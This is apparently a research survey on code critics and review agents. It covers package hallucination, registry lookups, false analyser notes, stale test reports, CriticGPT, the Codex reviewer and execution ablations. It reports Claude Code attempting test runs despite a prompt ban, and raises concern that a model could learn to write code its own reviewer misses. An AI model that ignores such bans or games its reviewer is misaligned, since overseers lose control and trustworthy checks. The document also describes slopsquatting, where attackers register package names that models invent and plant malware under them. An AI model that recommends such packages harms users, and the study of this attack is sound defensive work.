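When Findeis and colleagues tried Themis on their own datasets, it scored 48.0–49.5%, no better than guessing. They had no unit tests to give its code tool, and they say mistakes in their setup may have contributed to the low scores. Later work, such as *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains judges to write the code they run.

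## Documentation, package registries and static analysers as evidence

Some claims about code depend on facts outside the program. A test run may not settle these claims, but a critic can look up the facts. For example, a critic might say that a function doesn't exist in the version of a library that a project uses, or that the library's maintainers have deprecated the function, meaning it still works but they advise against using it. It might also say that a package is invented or has a known security flaw.

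| Claim | Where to look it up | What a run shows |
|---|---|---|
| A function exists in a given version | Documentation for that version | Whether it exists in the installed version |
| A function is deprecated | Documentation or release notes | Perhaps a warning, often nothing |
| A package is real | The package registry | An error if the package is missing |
| A package has a known vulnerability | A vulnerability database | Usually nothing |

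*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark that tests writing code for specific versions of Python libraries, includes a task that needs a Bessel function. Newer versions of PyTorch, a machine learning library, provide it as torch.special.i0, but a program for an older version has to use scipy.special.i0 from SciPy. If the critic runs the code with a newer version of PyTorch, the call to torch.special.i0 runs without error, although it would crash in a project that uses the older version.

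Execution can settle this question if the critic installs the right version. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) tests programs under both an old and a new version of a library, and leaves out tasks where GPT-5.4's program passed under both. Deprecated functions are harder to catch this way because they still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore gives programs a strict score, which rejects deprecated functions, and a lenient score, which accepts them and is close to what ordinary tests measure.

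Databases such as OSV list reported vulnerabilities and malicious packages. A match is good evidence of a problem, but a package with no entry may still be unsafe.

### Invented package names

Programmers download most Python packages from a registry called PyPI and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, an error known as package hallucination. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 16 models did this.

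One set of prompts came from popular Stack Overflow questions. For the other, a Llama 2 model turned descriptions of the most downloaded packages into programming tasks. The models being tested wrote 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

A program's code often makes it difficult to tell which packages it needs, because an import statement names a module, and the package that contains it may have a different name. For example, programs import the package opencv-python as cv2. Spracklen and colleagues took package names from installation commands, but these appeared in only 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code required and which ones the original task required. They compared every name with lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

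Of 2.23 million recommended packages, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%.

Many of the invented names recurred. When the researchers reran 500 of the prompts ten times each, the same invented name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find out which names a model tends to invent.

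In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The rate for the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was 4.8%, far below the rates for open models in 2024. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

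The two sets of rates are only loosely comparable. Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements, while most of the names in the 2024 study came from asking a model for a list. The newer models may also have seen the prompts in training. The 2024 models invented more names when a topic was recent, and these topics are no longer recent.

### Asking the model or consulting a list

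Without a tool, a critic can only judge from memory whether a package exists. Spracklen and colleagues asked models whether given names were valid Python packages. GPT-4 Turbo reached a precision and recall of 0.89 on names from its own output, but CodeLlama called most names valid, including invented ones.

They then tried two ways of using this kind of knowledge to reduce invented packages. In the first, the model checked its own list of packages and tried again if it considered any invalid, up to five times. In the second, the software searched a database of 20,000 popular packages for the five descriptions closest to the task and added them to the prompt before the model answered. The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that did not exist.

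| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| Model checks its own names | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Model receives real package names first | 12.2 | 13.4 |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which rarely identified the package names it had invented, but the list of real packages halved its rate of invented names. The two methods worked almost equally well for DeepSeek.

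A larger comparison, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), reports a similar pattern for Python. The average hallucination rate was 24.7% with no defence, 19.0% with self-checking and 11.5% with retrieval. Always choosing the most probable next token gave 19.3%, about the same as self-checking. The figures are based on different numbers of package names, from about 39,000 to 80,000, so the gaps between them are approximate.

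Retrieval here guides the model as it writes the code. A critic would more naturally look up each of the finished program's packages in the registry. If the registry has no package called fast-json-tools (a name made up for this example), the failed lookup shows that the program's installation command is wrong, and anyone can repeat the lookup.

The lookup can raise false alarms if the critic treats every missing name as an error. For instance, modules that come with Python are not on PyPI, and counting them as invented packages raised the 24.7% baseline to 32.3%. The first versions of Churilov's paper also overcounted invented packages, because they relied on old package lists and treated the names of imported modules as package names. Of the 1,394 mentions of invented packages they counted for Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 were correct imports of real packages, and another 51 were packages that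 already existed when the model wrote the code.

For the corrected figures, Churilov checked the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared each package's creation date with the time the model mentioned it, so a package somebody registered later still counted as an invention.

### What happens when somebody registers the name

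Anyone can upload a package to PyPI or npm under an unused name. In slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names it invents, and uploads malicious code under one of those names. The next time the model recommends that package, the installation succeeds.

Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how Bar Lanyado found that models repeatedly told users to install huggingface-cli, a package that did not exist. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated systems may account for some of these.

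A registry lookup would have exposed the mistake only until Lanyado registered the name. After that, the lookup would have correctly shown that the package exists, and a critic that checked nothing else would have approved the recommendation. Spracklen and colleagues therefore consider checking names against a registry an ineffective defence against attackers. Running the code is worse, because just installing a malicious package can execute the attacker's code.

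Registration of invented package names seems to be uncommon so far. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov classified as inventions, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. A lookup after six months would still have shown that almost 99% of the names were unregistered. Lookups are a good way to find installation commands that will fail, but they miss invented names that someone has since registered, including those used to distribute malware.

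A critic can catch some unsafe package names by checking records outside the package registry. The 2026 models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, which the registries later removed. For 13 of these names, npm had put up a placeholder, so checking only whether the package exists would succeed, while a search of OSV would return the malware report.

Another option is to check when a package was first registered. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model can't have learned about such a package in training, so it must have guessed the name. This test still works after an attacker registers the name, but it would also flag a legitimate new package that the model had found through a web search. It also can't catch a malicious package registered before the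 cutoff.

### Giving models current documentation

Most experiments on documentation give it to a model that writes code, so their results only suggest how it might affect a critic. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested documentation retrieval on four less common Python libraries with a total of 1,017 functions and other interfaces. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that accuracy fell from 0.66–0.82 to 0.22–0.39 without the documentation's code examples. A critic that retrieves only a function's description may therefore miss the most useful part of the page.

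Documentation for the right version can also help. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* cites LibEvolutionEval, a benchmark covering eight changing libraries, where retrieving version-specific documentation improved code completion. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, retrieval improved results moderately and had the smallest gap between the lenient and strict scores (3.66 points), so models with retrieval relied less on deprecated functions.

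Access to the information does not always improve results. In the Bessel function task from *GitChameleon 2.0*, the coding assistant Zencoder failed even though it could search the internet for the correct call. In *WybeCoder* (2026), the researchers had identified missing knowledge of the library for Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, as a limiting factor, so they gave the model two tools for searching it. The pass rate did not improve, and the extra searches made the system more expensive to run.

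There is less evidence on how much harm a wrong page does. The models in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* tolerated some noise in what they retrieved, but irrelevant text may be easier to ignore than a plausible page for the wrong version. In ClashEval, a study of question answering, models replaced their own correct answer with an incorrect retrieved one more than 60% of the time, though less often when the error was implausible. An outdated documentation page is usually plausible because it was once correct.

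One remedy is to filter the pages before the model reads them. The system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reduces each page to a list of import statements and short working examples. A second step discards outdated, redundant or incompatible references and passes the rest to the code generator.

No known experiment isolates the effect of web search on a critic of code, so the evidence for giving such a critic a search engine is indirect. Search helped CRITIC with factual questions and helped judges check prose claim by claim, and documentation often helps models write code. A direct test would give the same critic the same faulty and correct programs with and without search. The faults would need to depend on library versions, because a critic can find most mistakes in a short algorithm without looking anything up.

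### Critics that trust a static analyser

A static analyser inspects code without running it and reports possible faults. It may wrongly report that a safety check is missing or that one is present.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how critics use such reports when looking for security flaws in C and C++ functions. The functions came from PrimeVul, which pairs vulnerable functions with their fixed versions. For each function, the researchers' own analyser wrote notes on risky operations, such as reading from an array. A note could include assurances about conditions that always hold at that point and concerns about what the function does not guarantee.

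The researchers then falsified some of the notes. One function uses a number called pps_id without first checking that it isn't negative. For this function, they wrote the false assurance that "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)", but line 12 only returns −1. For fixed functions, they wrote false warnings that an existing check did not protect the operation. A critic could refute either kind of note by reading the function.

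Showing all the correct notes raised accuracy by only about two points for the two DeepSeek configurations tested, which could be chance. The next table compares false notes with correct notes about the same operations, using the percentage of functions judged correctly. A lower score means more missed bugs in the vulnerable functions and more false alarms in the fixed ones.

| Critic | Vulnerable, correct notes | Vulnerable, false assurances | Fixed, correct notes | Fixed, false warnings |
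|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 | 64 | 67 | 79 |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87 | 90 | 37 | 55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97 | 83 | 29 | 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88 | 87 | 31 | 39 |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss more bugs. The larger deepseek-v4-pro lost even more points, but on only 29 functions, too few to rule out chance. False warnings did not increase false alarms for any of the four critics, and significantly reduced them for the first two. A warning seems to make the critic look for the supposedly missing check and clear the function when it finds it.

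The other two critics appear immune to false assurances, but both flagged most functions whatever the notes claimed. To reduce the effect of this tendency, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in the direction of its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | correct notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false warning) − P(vulnerable | correct notes)]

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers fixed ones. A is zero if the critic followed both kinds of note equally, and positive if it followed false assurances more. The researchers fixed this measure in advance for seven further models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. A averaged 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24, and was positive for six of the seven. False assurances significantly lowered the detection of vulnerabilities in four of them, by 13 to 19 points.

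The prompt may have encouraged the critics to trust the notes without checking them, because it described the analysis as "exact for this function's code". But that description covered warnings as well as assurances, so it doesn't explain why the critics treated the two differently.

#### Checking the notes against the code

The critics could often detect a false assurance when they checked it. In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed a note in 80% of its answers when the warnings were false, but in only 28% when the assurances were false. When Liu and Gao asked the same model in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. Most of the difference in the audits therefore came from which notes the model checked.

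Telling the critic to be careful did not reliably improve its accuracy. On the first set of functions, rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% when the assurances were false. On a second set, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the cited line of code next to each note did not help, even though that line contradicted the false assurance.

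Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One request checked every note against the code, and the auditing critic then received the confirmed notes and a list of those that the code contradicted. On functions from 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without lowering it when the notes were correct. Qwen-plus's accuracy under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, and its accuracy on vulnerable functions with correct notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

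The extra step doubles the number of requests. In a separate test with deepseek-chat, it also wrongly refuted 45% of the correct concerns, compared with 2% of the correct assurances. These errors did not lower deepseek-chat's accuracy in the final test, but a critic that relied more on the checker's results could dismiss real bugs.

The researchers falsified the notes behind these results and showed each function without the rest of its program. Real analysers make different mistakes, and a false assurance about code in another file could be harder to disprove. The experiment is still a reason to check an analyser's assurances, as well as its warnings, before a critic relies on them.

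### Test results from an earlier version of the program

Test output can become outdated as soon as the program changes. Gao and colleagues found that models broke correct programs after reading old test failures. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received a correct program that encoded text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet, along with the failure report from an earlier version that moved letters 12 places. In all five runs, the model changed the 4 back to 12.

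The inputs and expected outputs in that report were correct, and only the implication that the current program had failed was false. Checking the expected values can catch the faulty tests that models write for themselves, but it would have found nothing wrong here.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether any additional text would have the same effect. Each model started from a correct program 135 times under each condition and could return it unchanged. The table shows how many programs each model broke.

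| Information given | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Test details from the current program | 5 | 4 |
| A statement that no results were available | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the old report | 2 | 17 |
| Test failures from the earlier version | 12 | 34 |

The 14-billion-parameter model broke 17 programs after reading neutral text, half as many as after reading outdated test failures, so part of the damage may come from asking the model to revise a working program without useful information. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between outdated failures and neutral text was not statistically significant, but the difference between outdated and current test details was.

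Software can prevent this kind of mix-up by storing a hash with each test report. A hash is a short string computed from the program's text, and it changes whenever the text does. Before the model reads a report, the software compares the stored hash with the current program's hash and reruns the tests if the two hashes differ.

When the researchers applied this rule to their recorded runs, it caught every case in which an outdated report had led to a broken program. This result was guaranteed because every outdated report came from a different program text. In a new experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, they combined the rule with a second safeguard that rejected changes which failed additional tests. The model broke 13 of 135 correct programs without the safeguards and none with them, but the safeguards also reduced the number of faulty programs it repaired from 100 to 93 of 135.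 The experiment can't separate the effect of the hash from that of the additional tests. A matching hash also doesn't show whether the tests are right.

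## OpenAI's code reviewers: CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer

OpenAI has published results for two code critics. CriticGPT, from June 2024, had no tools and read mostly short programs. The newer critic is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the early code model of the same name), and can read a whole repository and run code.

### CriticGPT, a critic without tools

ChatGPT is trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare its answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and ChatGPT learns to write answers that score highly. If the raters overlook a bug, the training can reward it. To help raters catch bugs, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a GPT-4 model to quote parts of an answer and comment on what is wrong with them (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

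Ordinary answers were poor training material. Many contain no serious bug, and raters often disagree about which of two critiques is better. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert bugs:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (The researchers did not strictly enforce this.)
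3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques and their own description.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and the critic learns to write critiques that score highly.

The contractor knows what the bug is, so checking whether a critique mentions it is easy. Critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse in automated evaluations.

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside the directory /safedir. Its function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", which is also true of a file in a directory called /safedir-old. CriticGPT pointed out this security hole. In the same critique, it also criticized the function for only being able to read files, although the task didn't require writing to them.

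#### Comparison with human reviewers

Contractors also wrote critiques without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Unlike CriticGPT, they could run the code and consult manuals, but CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they lacked knowledge of particular libraries.

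Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made. The second figure is a better guide to ordinary use, since CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs. But ChatGPT's bugs were ones that a person had already caught, so they were probably easier for the human reviewers.

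#### Invented bugs and the human partner

CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did. In one example, it critiqued a short encryption program that used the Python library pycryptodome. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of its comments describes a bug that doesn't exist, but they don't say which. A likely candidate is the claim that the library's preferred import name is Cryptodome. That name belongs to a separate package, pycryptodomex. A critic with a search tool could have found this in the documentation.

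The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported. They forced it to begin quoting another part of the answer, sampled four continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and repeated this for four rounds. This gave 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 critiques, from which they chose the one with the highest value of

reward score + length weight × number of quoted passages

A larger weight favours longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones.

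Pairing CriticGPT with a person improved this trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than critiques written by people working alone.

Contractors preferred critiques that other contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help to those written without it 60.4% of the time. This figure measures preference, but OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), presents it as people with CriticGPT outperforming those without it.

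In a more direct test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers had sampled many programs to find correct solutions but only one critique of each, and they suspect that the critic needed more computation. Running the benchmark's tests would have shown which solution was correct.

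### The Codex reviewer

Developers usually propose changes to a project in a pull request, whose diff lists the lines added and removed. A bug that involves other files may not be visible in the diff. For instance, if a change swaps the order of a function's two arguments, the new code may look fine while a call elsewhere in the project still uses the old order.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer that can open those other files and run code. OpenAI trained it as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day.

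#### When a comment is worth posting

A reviewer that raises many false alarms soon loses its users. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer's comments to maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

The first term is the chance that the comment is right multiplied by the loss it would prevent. The second is the effort of checking the comment, which the developer spends whether or not the comment is right. The last is the chance that the comment is wrong multiplied by the additional damage from a false alarm, such as an unnecessary change to working code.

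The researchers don't give these values, so the numbers below are invented. They are in minutes of a developer's time, and a false alarm wastes 30 minutes in every row.

| Comment | Chance of being right | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss of user data | 50% | 180 | 15 | +60 |
| Possible minor bug | 50% | 30 | 15 | −15 |
| Same minor bug, with a run that shows it | 90% | 30 | 5 | +19 |
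| Typo in a private notebook | 100% | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The first row works out to 0.5 × 180 − 15 − 0.5 × 30 = 60. The second comment is equally likely to be right, but it isn't worth posting because the bug is less serious. The typo is certain to be real but isn't worth anyone's attention.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth posting:

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

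With 15 minutes of checking, this threshold is 21% for the data loss and 75% for the minor bug. A tool can make the critic's claim more likely to be right and quicker to check. In the third row, cutting the checking time to five minutes lowers the threshold to 58%, and the run raises the chance that the claim is right well above that.

Checking a comment can take far longer than 15 minutes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz describes first thinking a Codex comment was wrong, then needing an hour to discover it was right. If every check took an hour, a comment that saved only 30 minutes would never be worth posting.

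The best threshold also varies between projects, since a bug in a payment system does more harm than one in a throwaway script. Developers can therefore tell the reviewer what to look for, in a single request or in an instruction file kept with the code. Instructing GPT-5 to report everything it could find raised its recall and lowered its precision.

#### What the tools added

OpenAI had experienced software engineers judge reviews of recent commits (saved changes) from popular open-source projects. They assessed how many comments were incorrect, how many pointed to something important, and how many the reviewer made per pull request.

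GPT-5 found many important problems when given only the diff, but it also raised many false alarms. According to Trębacz and colleagues, access to the repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Comments from GPT-5-Codex, which was also trained to review code, were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

This is direct evidence that tools can improve a critic's precision and recall together, whereas changing its instructions mostly trades one for the other. But OpenAI was measuring its own product and doesn't state in the post's text how many commits the engineers judged. It also reports only the combined effect of repository access and execution, so either reading the other files or running the code might account for nearly all of the improvement. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.1-Codex, which had repository access and special supporting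 software, with GPT-5. The difference there could come from the model, the software or the access.

The post calls repository-wide tools and execution "necessary", which is stronger than this evidence supports, since GPT-5 found many important problems from the diff alone. The engineers' judgments are also uncertain. Trębacz says even experienced engineers find it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code is correct, so these engineers may have marked some correct comments as false alarms.

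#### Comments that led to changes

In deployment, the people who wrote the code usually judge the comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex cloud, the version of the agent that runs on OpenAI's servers. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Inside OpenAI, 52.7% of comments lead to a change. More than 80% of reactions to comments are positive, though people who react may differ from those who don't.

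These rates don't measure the reviewer's precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about a minor problem or postpone the fix. Authors may also accept a wrong comment, especially if Codex offers to make the change for them. The rates don't measure recall either, because a bug that the reviewer misses produces no comment.

Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates for the two kinds of code as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on code from its own model, but acknowledge that the pull requests may differ in other ways. The comparison would not reveal a requirement that Codex misunderstood both when writing the code and when reviewing it, because there would be no comment for the author to accept or reject. The earlier experiments with self-written tests found some mistakes of this kind. Trębacz also warns that a model could learn to write code that its own reviewer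 fails to flag.

Another risk is that developers come to treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz says some already do. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix, which would suggest that this reliance has not yet done much harm. But it gives no figures or comparison group, and other changes at the company could have had the same effect.

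#### How much computation a review needs

Finding a fault can take less work than writing the program, because one failing input, like the four-element list for the median function, shows that the program is wrong. It is harder to show that the program works on every input.

Trębacz and colleagues tested how much computation the reviewer needs. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had reported in OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed. They ran GPT-5.1-Codex on the same code with different limits on how much text it could generate while reasoning, and counted how many of the known problems it found.

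The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the budget used to write the code. It found more of them in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and cutting the budget hurt its reviews of Codex's code more. A small review budget may therefore be less adequate for Codex's code, which is the code OpenAI most wants to check.

The test counts only bugs that are already known. Suppose some code contains 100 serious bugs, the earlier reviewer found 40 of them, and the new reviewer finds 36 of those 40. The new reviewer's recall on the test is 90%, but its true recall could be anywhere from 36%, if it finds none of the other 60 bugs, to 96%, if it finds them all. The known bugs are also probably easier than average for the new reviewer to find, because a similar model has already found them.

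Trębacz and colleagues say that a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration, meaning how well the reviewer's confidence matched its accuracy. The list of known bugs can't establish this alone, because a comment about something not on the list could be a false alarm or a real bug that the list missed. The researchers acknowledge that a person would have to check.

#### Separate checkers for training and deployment

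OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code, but it keeps them separate from the reviewer that developers see. A checker used in training can report anything suspicious to miss fewer bugs, because no developer has to spend 15 minutes on each false alarm. It can also have extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer often has an incomplete description of what the code should do, and it may flag an intentional choice as a bug. The critics that Jin and Chen tested often invented requirements.

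Using one checker for both purposes could make it worse at each. Trębacz and colleagues say that a model that learned to satisfy the deployed reviewer might write overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. For example, a reviewer that repeatedly recommended more input checks could train the model to add unnecessary ones.

But this can also happen with a separate training checker if its false alarms follow a pattern. McAleese and colleagues raised a similar concern that consistent biases in CriticGPT could affect the human ratings used for training. OpenAI's reasons for the separation are plausible, but the post describes no experiment comparing one shared checker with two separate ones.

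### Independent tests in 2026

The Codex reviewer has changed since the December post. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* now recommends GPT-5.5 and includes a review prompt for it. Tests by other researchers therefore measure whichever version was running at the time. They also compare whole products, so they can't isolate the effect of the tools either.

In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested four review tools on 184 pull requests from 67 projects. They turned human reviewers' comments into 234 tests, each of which failed on the original code and passed on the fixed code. Each tool reviewed the code, a coding agent revised it based on the review, and the researchers then ran the tests. Most of the tests inspect the code's text, and only 42 run it. The last three columns give the percentage of tests passed.

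| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests that run the code | Tests that inspect its text | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0 | 23.4 | 24.8 |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1 | 19.8 | 23.1 |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 20.1 |

Codex came last overall but tied for first on the tests that run the code. It also made far fewer comments. Its 324 comments led to about 47 passed tests, or one for every seven comments, while Claude Code needed about 18 comments for each passed test. One would expect this from a reviewer built to comment only on important issues.

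The tests that inspect the text can also require a particular solution. In one case, a human reviewer wanted the length limit removed from a database field. Claude Code flagged the limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed the test. The overall scores therefore measure agreement with particular human reviewers as well as the ability to find bugs.

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tracked what developers did after a review. It collected pull requests from public GitHub projects and used a language model to match each tool's suggestions to later changes. Precision is the share of suggestions that developers acted on, and recall is the share of fixed problems that the tool had mentioned. In a month of data from March and April 2026, Codex had a precision of 67.4%, which ranked fourth of 11 tools, and a recall of 33.7%, which ranked tenth.

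The precision figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, because CodeReviewBench leaves out pull requests that got no response after the review. CodeReviewBench also averages precision over pull requests, so a pull request with one comment counts as much as one with ten.

Some of Codex's precision may come from the kinds of projects that use it. Over a slightly longer period, its precision was 4.6 points higher than that of the other tools combined. Adjusting for nine characteristics of the pull requests, such as their size and programming language, reduced the gap to 0.5 points, which was no longer statistically significant. However, one of the nine was the number of suggestions. Codex is designed to gain precision partly by making fewer suggestions, so the adjustment may have removed some of the benefit it was meant to measure.

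Martian maintains CodeReviewBench and employs most of the researchers who worked on it. Two others work for Greptile and Augment, which sell competing reviewers. In the researchers' own check, the benchmark's automatic matching agreed with human judgments in 85.6% of the clear cases.

Other 2026 results suggest that low recall is common among AI reviewers. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested them on known bugs from real projects, with access to the full repository, and even the best systems found only about a third of the bugs. Developers also reject many comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined more than 31,000 developer responses to review comments by CodeRabbit, another commercial tool, and found that 36.4% accepted the comment and 56.3% rejected it.

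A reviewer with access to the repository can still be imprecise. The CodeReviewBench researchers built a simple reviewer that could retrieve related code from the project and run a linter, which checks for common mistakes without running the code. On 50 pull requests whose problems experts had labelled, its precision was about 16%, compared with a median of 44.5% for commercial tools. Its recall was 35.0%, compared with 46.7% for the commercial tools, and stayed the same with three different combinations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The researchers attribute the gap to how commercial products select context and filter comments before posting them.

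## Repair agents with code execution taken away

OpenAI tested repository access and code execution together, so the effect of running the code can't be separated out from its results. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) isolated that effect for coding agents that fix bugs. Such an agent is a language model that works in many steps, using software to search files, edit them and run commands. The agents could read and edit the whole repository in every condition, and the researchers varied only how freely they could run its code.

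These agents normally run tests. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per problem in 7,745 public records of earlier repair attempts.

### Real bugs and hidden tests

The problems came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request that resolved a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) and changed the project's tests. The agent receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the pull request, then writes a patch (a set of code changes). To score the patch, the benchmark runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. The agent doesn't see these tests, so it gets no feedback from them.

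Lin and colleagues took the first 100 problems from each of two subsets, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. People had screened the problems in Verified for quality. Three agents attempted every problem: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each worked under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts:

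1. No execution.
2. A budget of one test run.
3. A budget of three test runs.
4. Unlimited execution, with a reminder that each run has a cost.
5. Unlimited execution, with no reminder.

### How the researchers blocked execution

In the first condition, the researchers instructed the agent in its prompt not to run tests or project scripts. They also left out each project's dependencies, so most of the project's code would crash if the agent ran it. The agent could still use a basic Python interpreter for short commands.

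Codex obeyed the ban on running code almost perfectly. Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per problem, and roughly half of these attempts returned a usable pass or fail result. They were concentrated in 18 of the Lite problems and 16 of the Verified ones. With unlimited execution, Claude Code got about five usable results per problem, so the ban removed most, but not all, of its execution feedback.

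The two budgets worked less well. On Lite, Claude Code attempted 6.4 test runs per problem with a budget of one, and OpenCode attempted 12.9, more than it did with no limit. For these two agents, the middle conditions show only the effect of mentioning a budget.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Agent and subset | No execution | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | Unlimited |
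|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Together, the two commercial agents solved 274 of 400 problems without execution and 279 with unlimited execution, a gap of 1.25 percentage points. OpenCode solved 20 of 200 either way.

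OpenCode did best with a budget of one run. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that a small model benefits from a single well-chosen test, but that explanation is doubtful because OpenCode attempted 11 to 13 runs per problem under that budget. A simpler explanation is that it finished more often. It produced a patch for 150 of the 200 problems with a budget of one run, but for only 106 with unlimited execution, where test output tended to fill the model's context window.

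### Comparing the same problem with and without execution

Each of the three agents attempted the same 200 problems in both conditions, giving 600 pairs of results.

| Agent | Solved both ways | Failed both ways | Solved only with execution | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 116 | 58 | 15 | 11 |
| Codex | 141 | 48 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenCode | 12 | 172 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 269 | 278 | 29 | 24 |

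The outcome was the same in 547 pairs and changed in 53, with 29 changing in one direction and 24 in the other. Lin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that changed and checks whether one direction is more common than chance would explain. A fair coin tossed 53 times would split at least this unevenly more than half the time, so these results are no evidence that execution helps.

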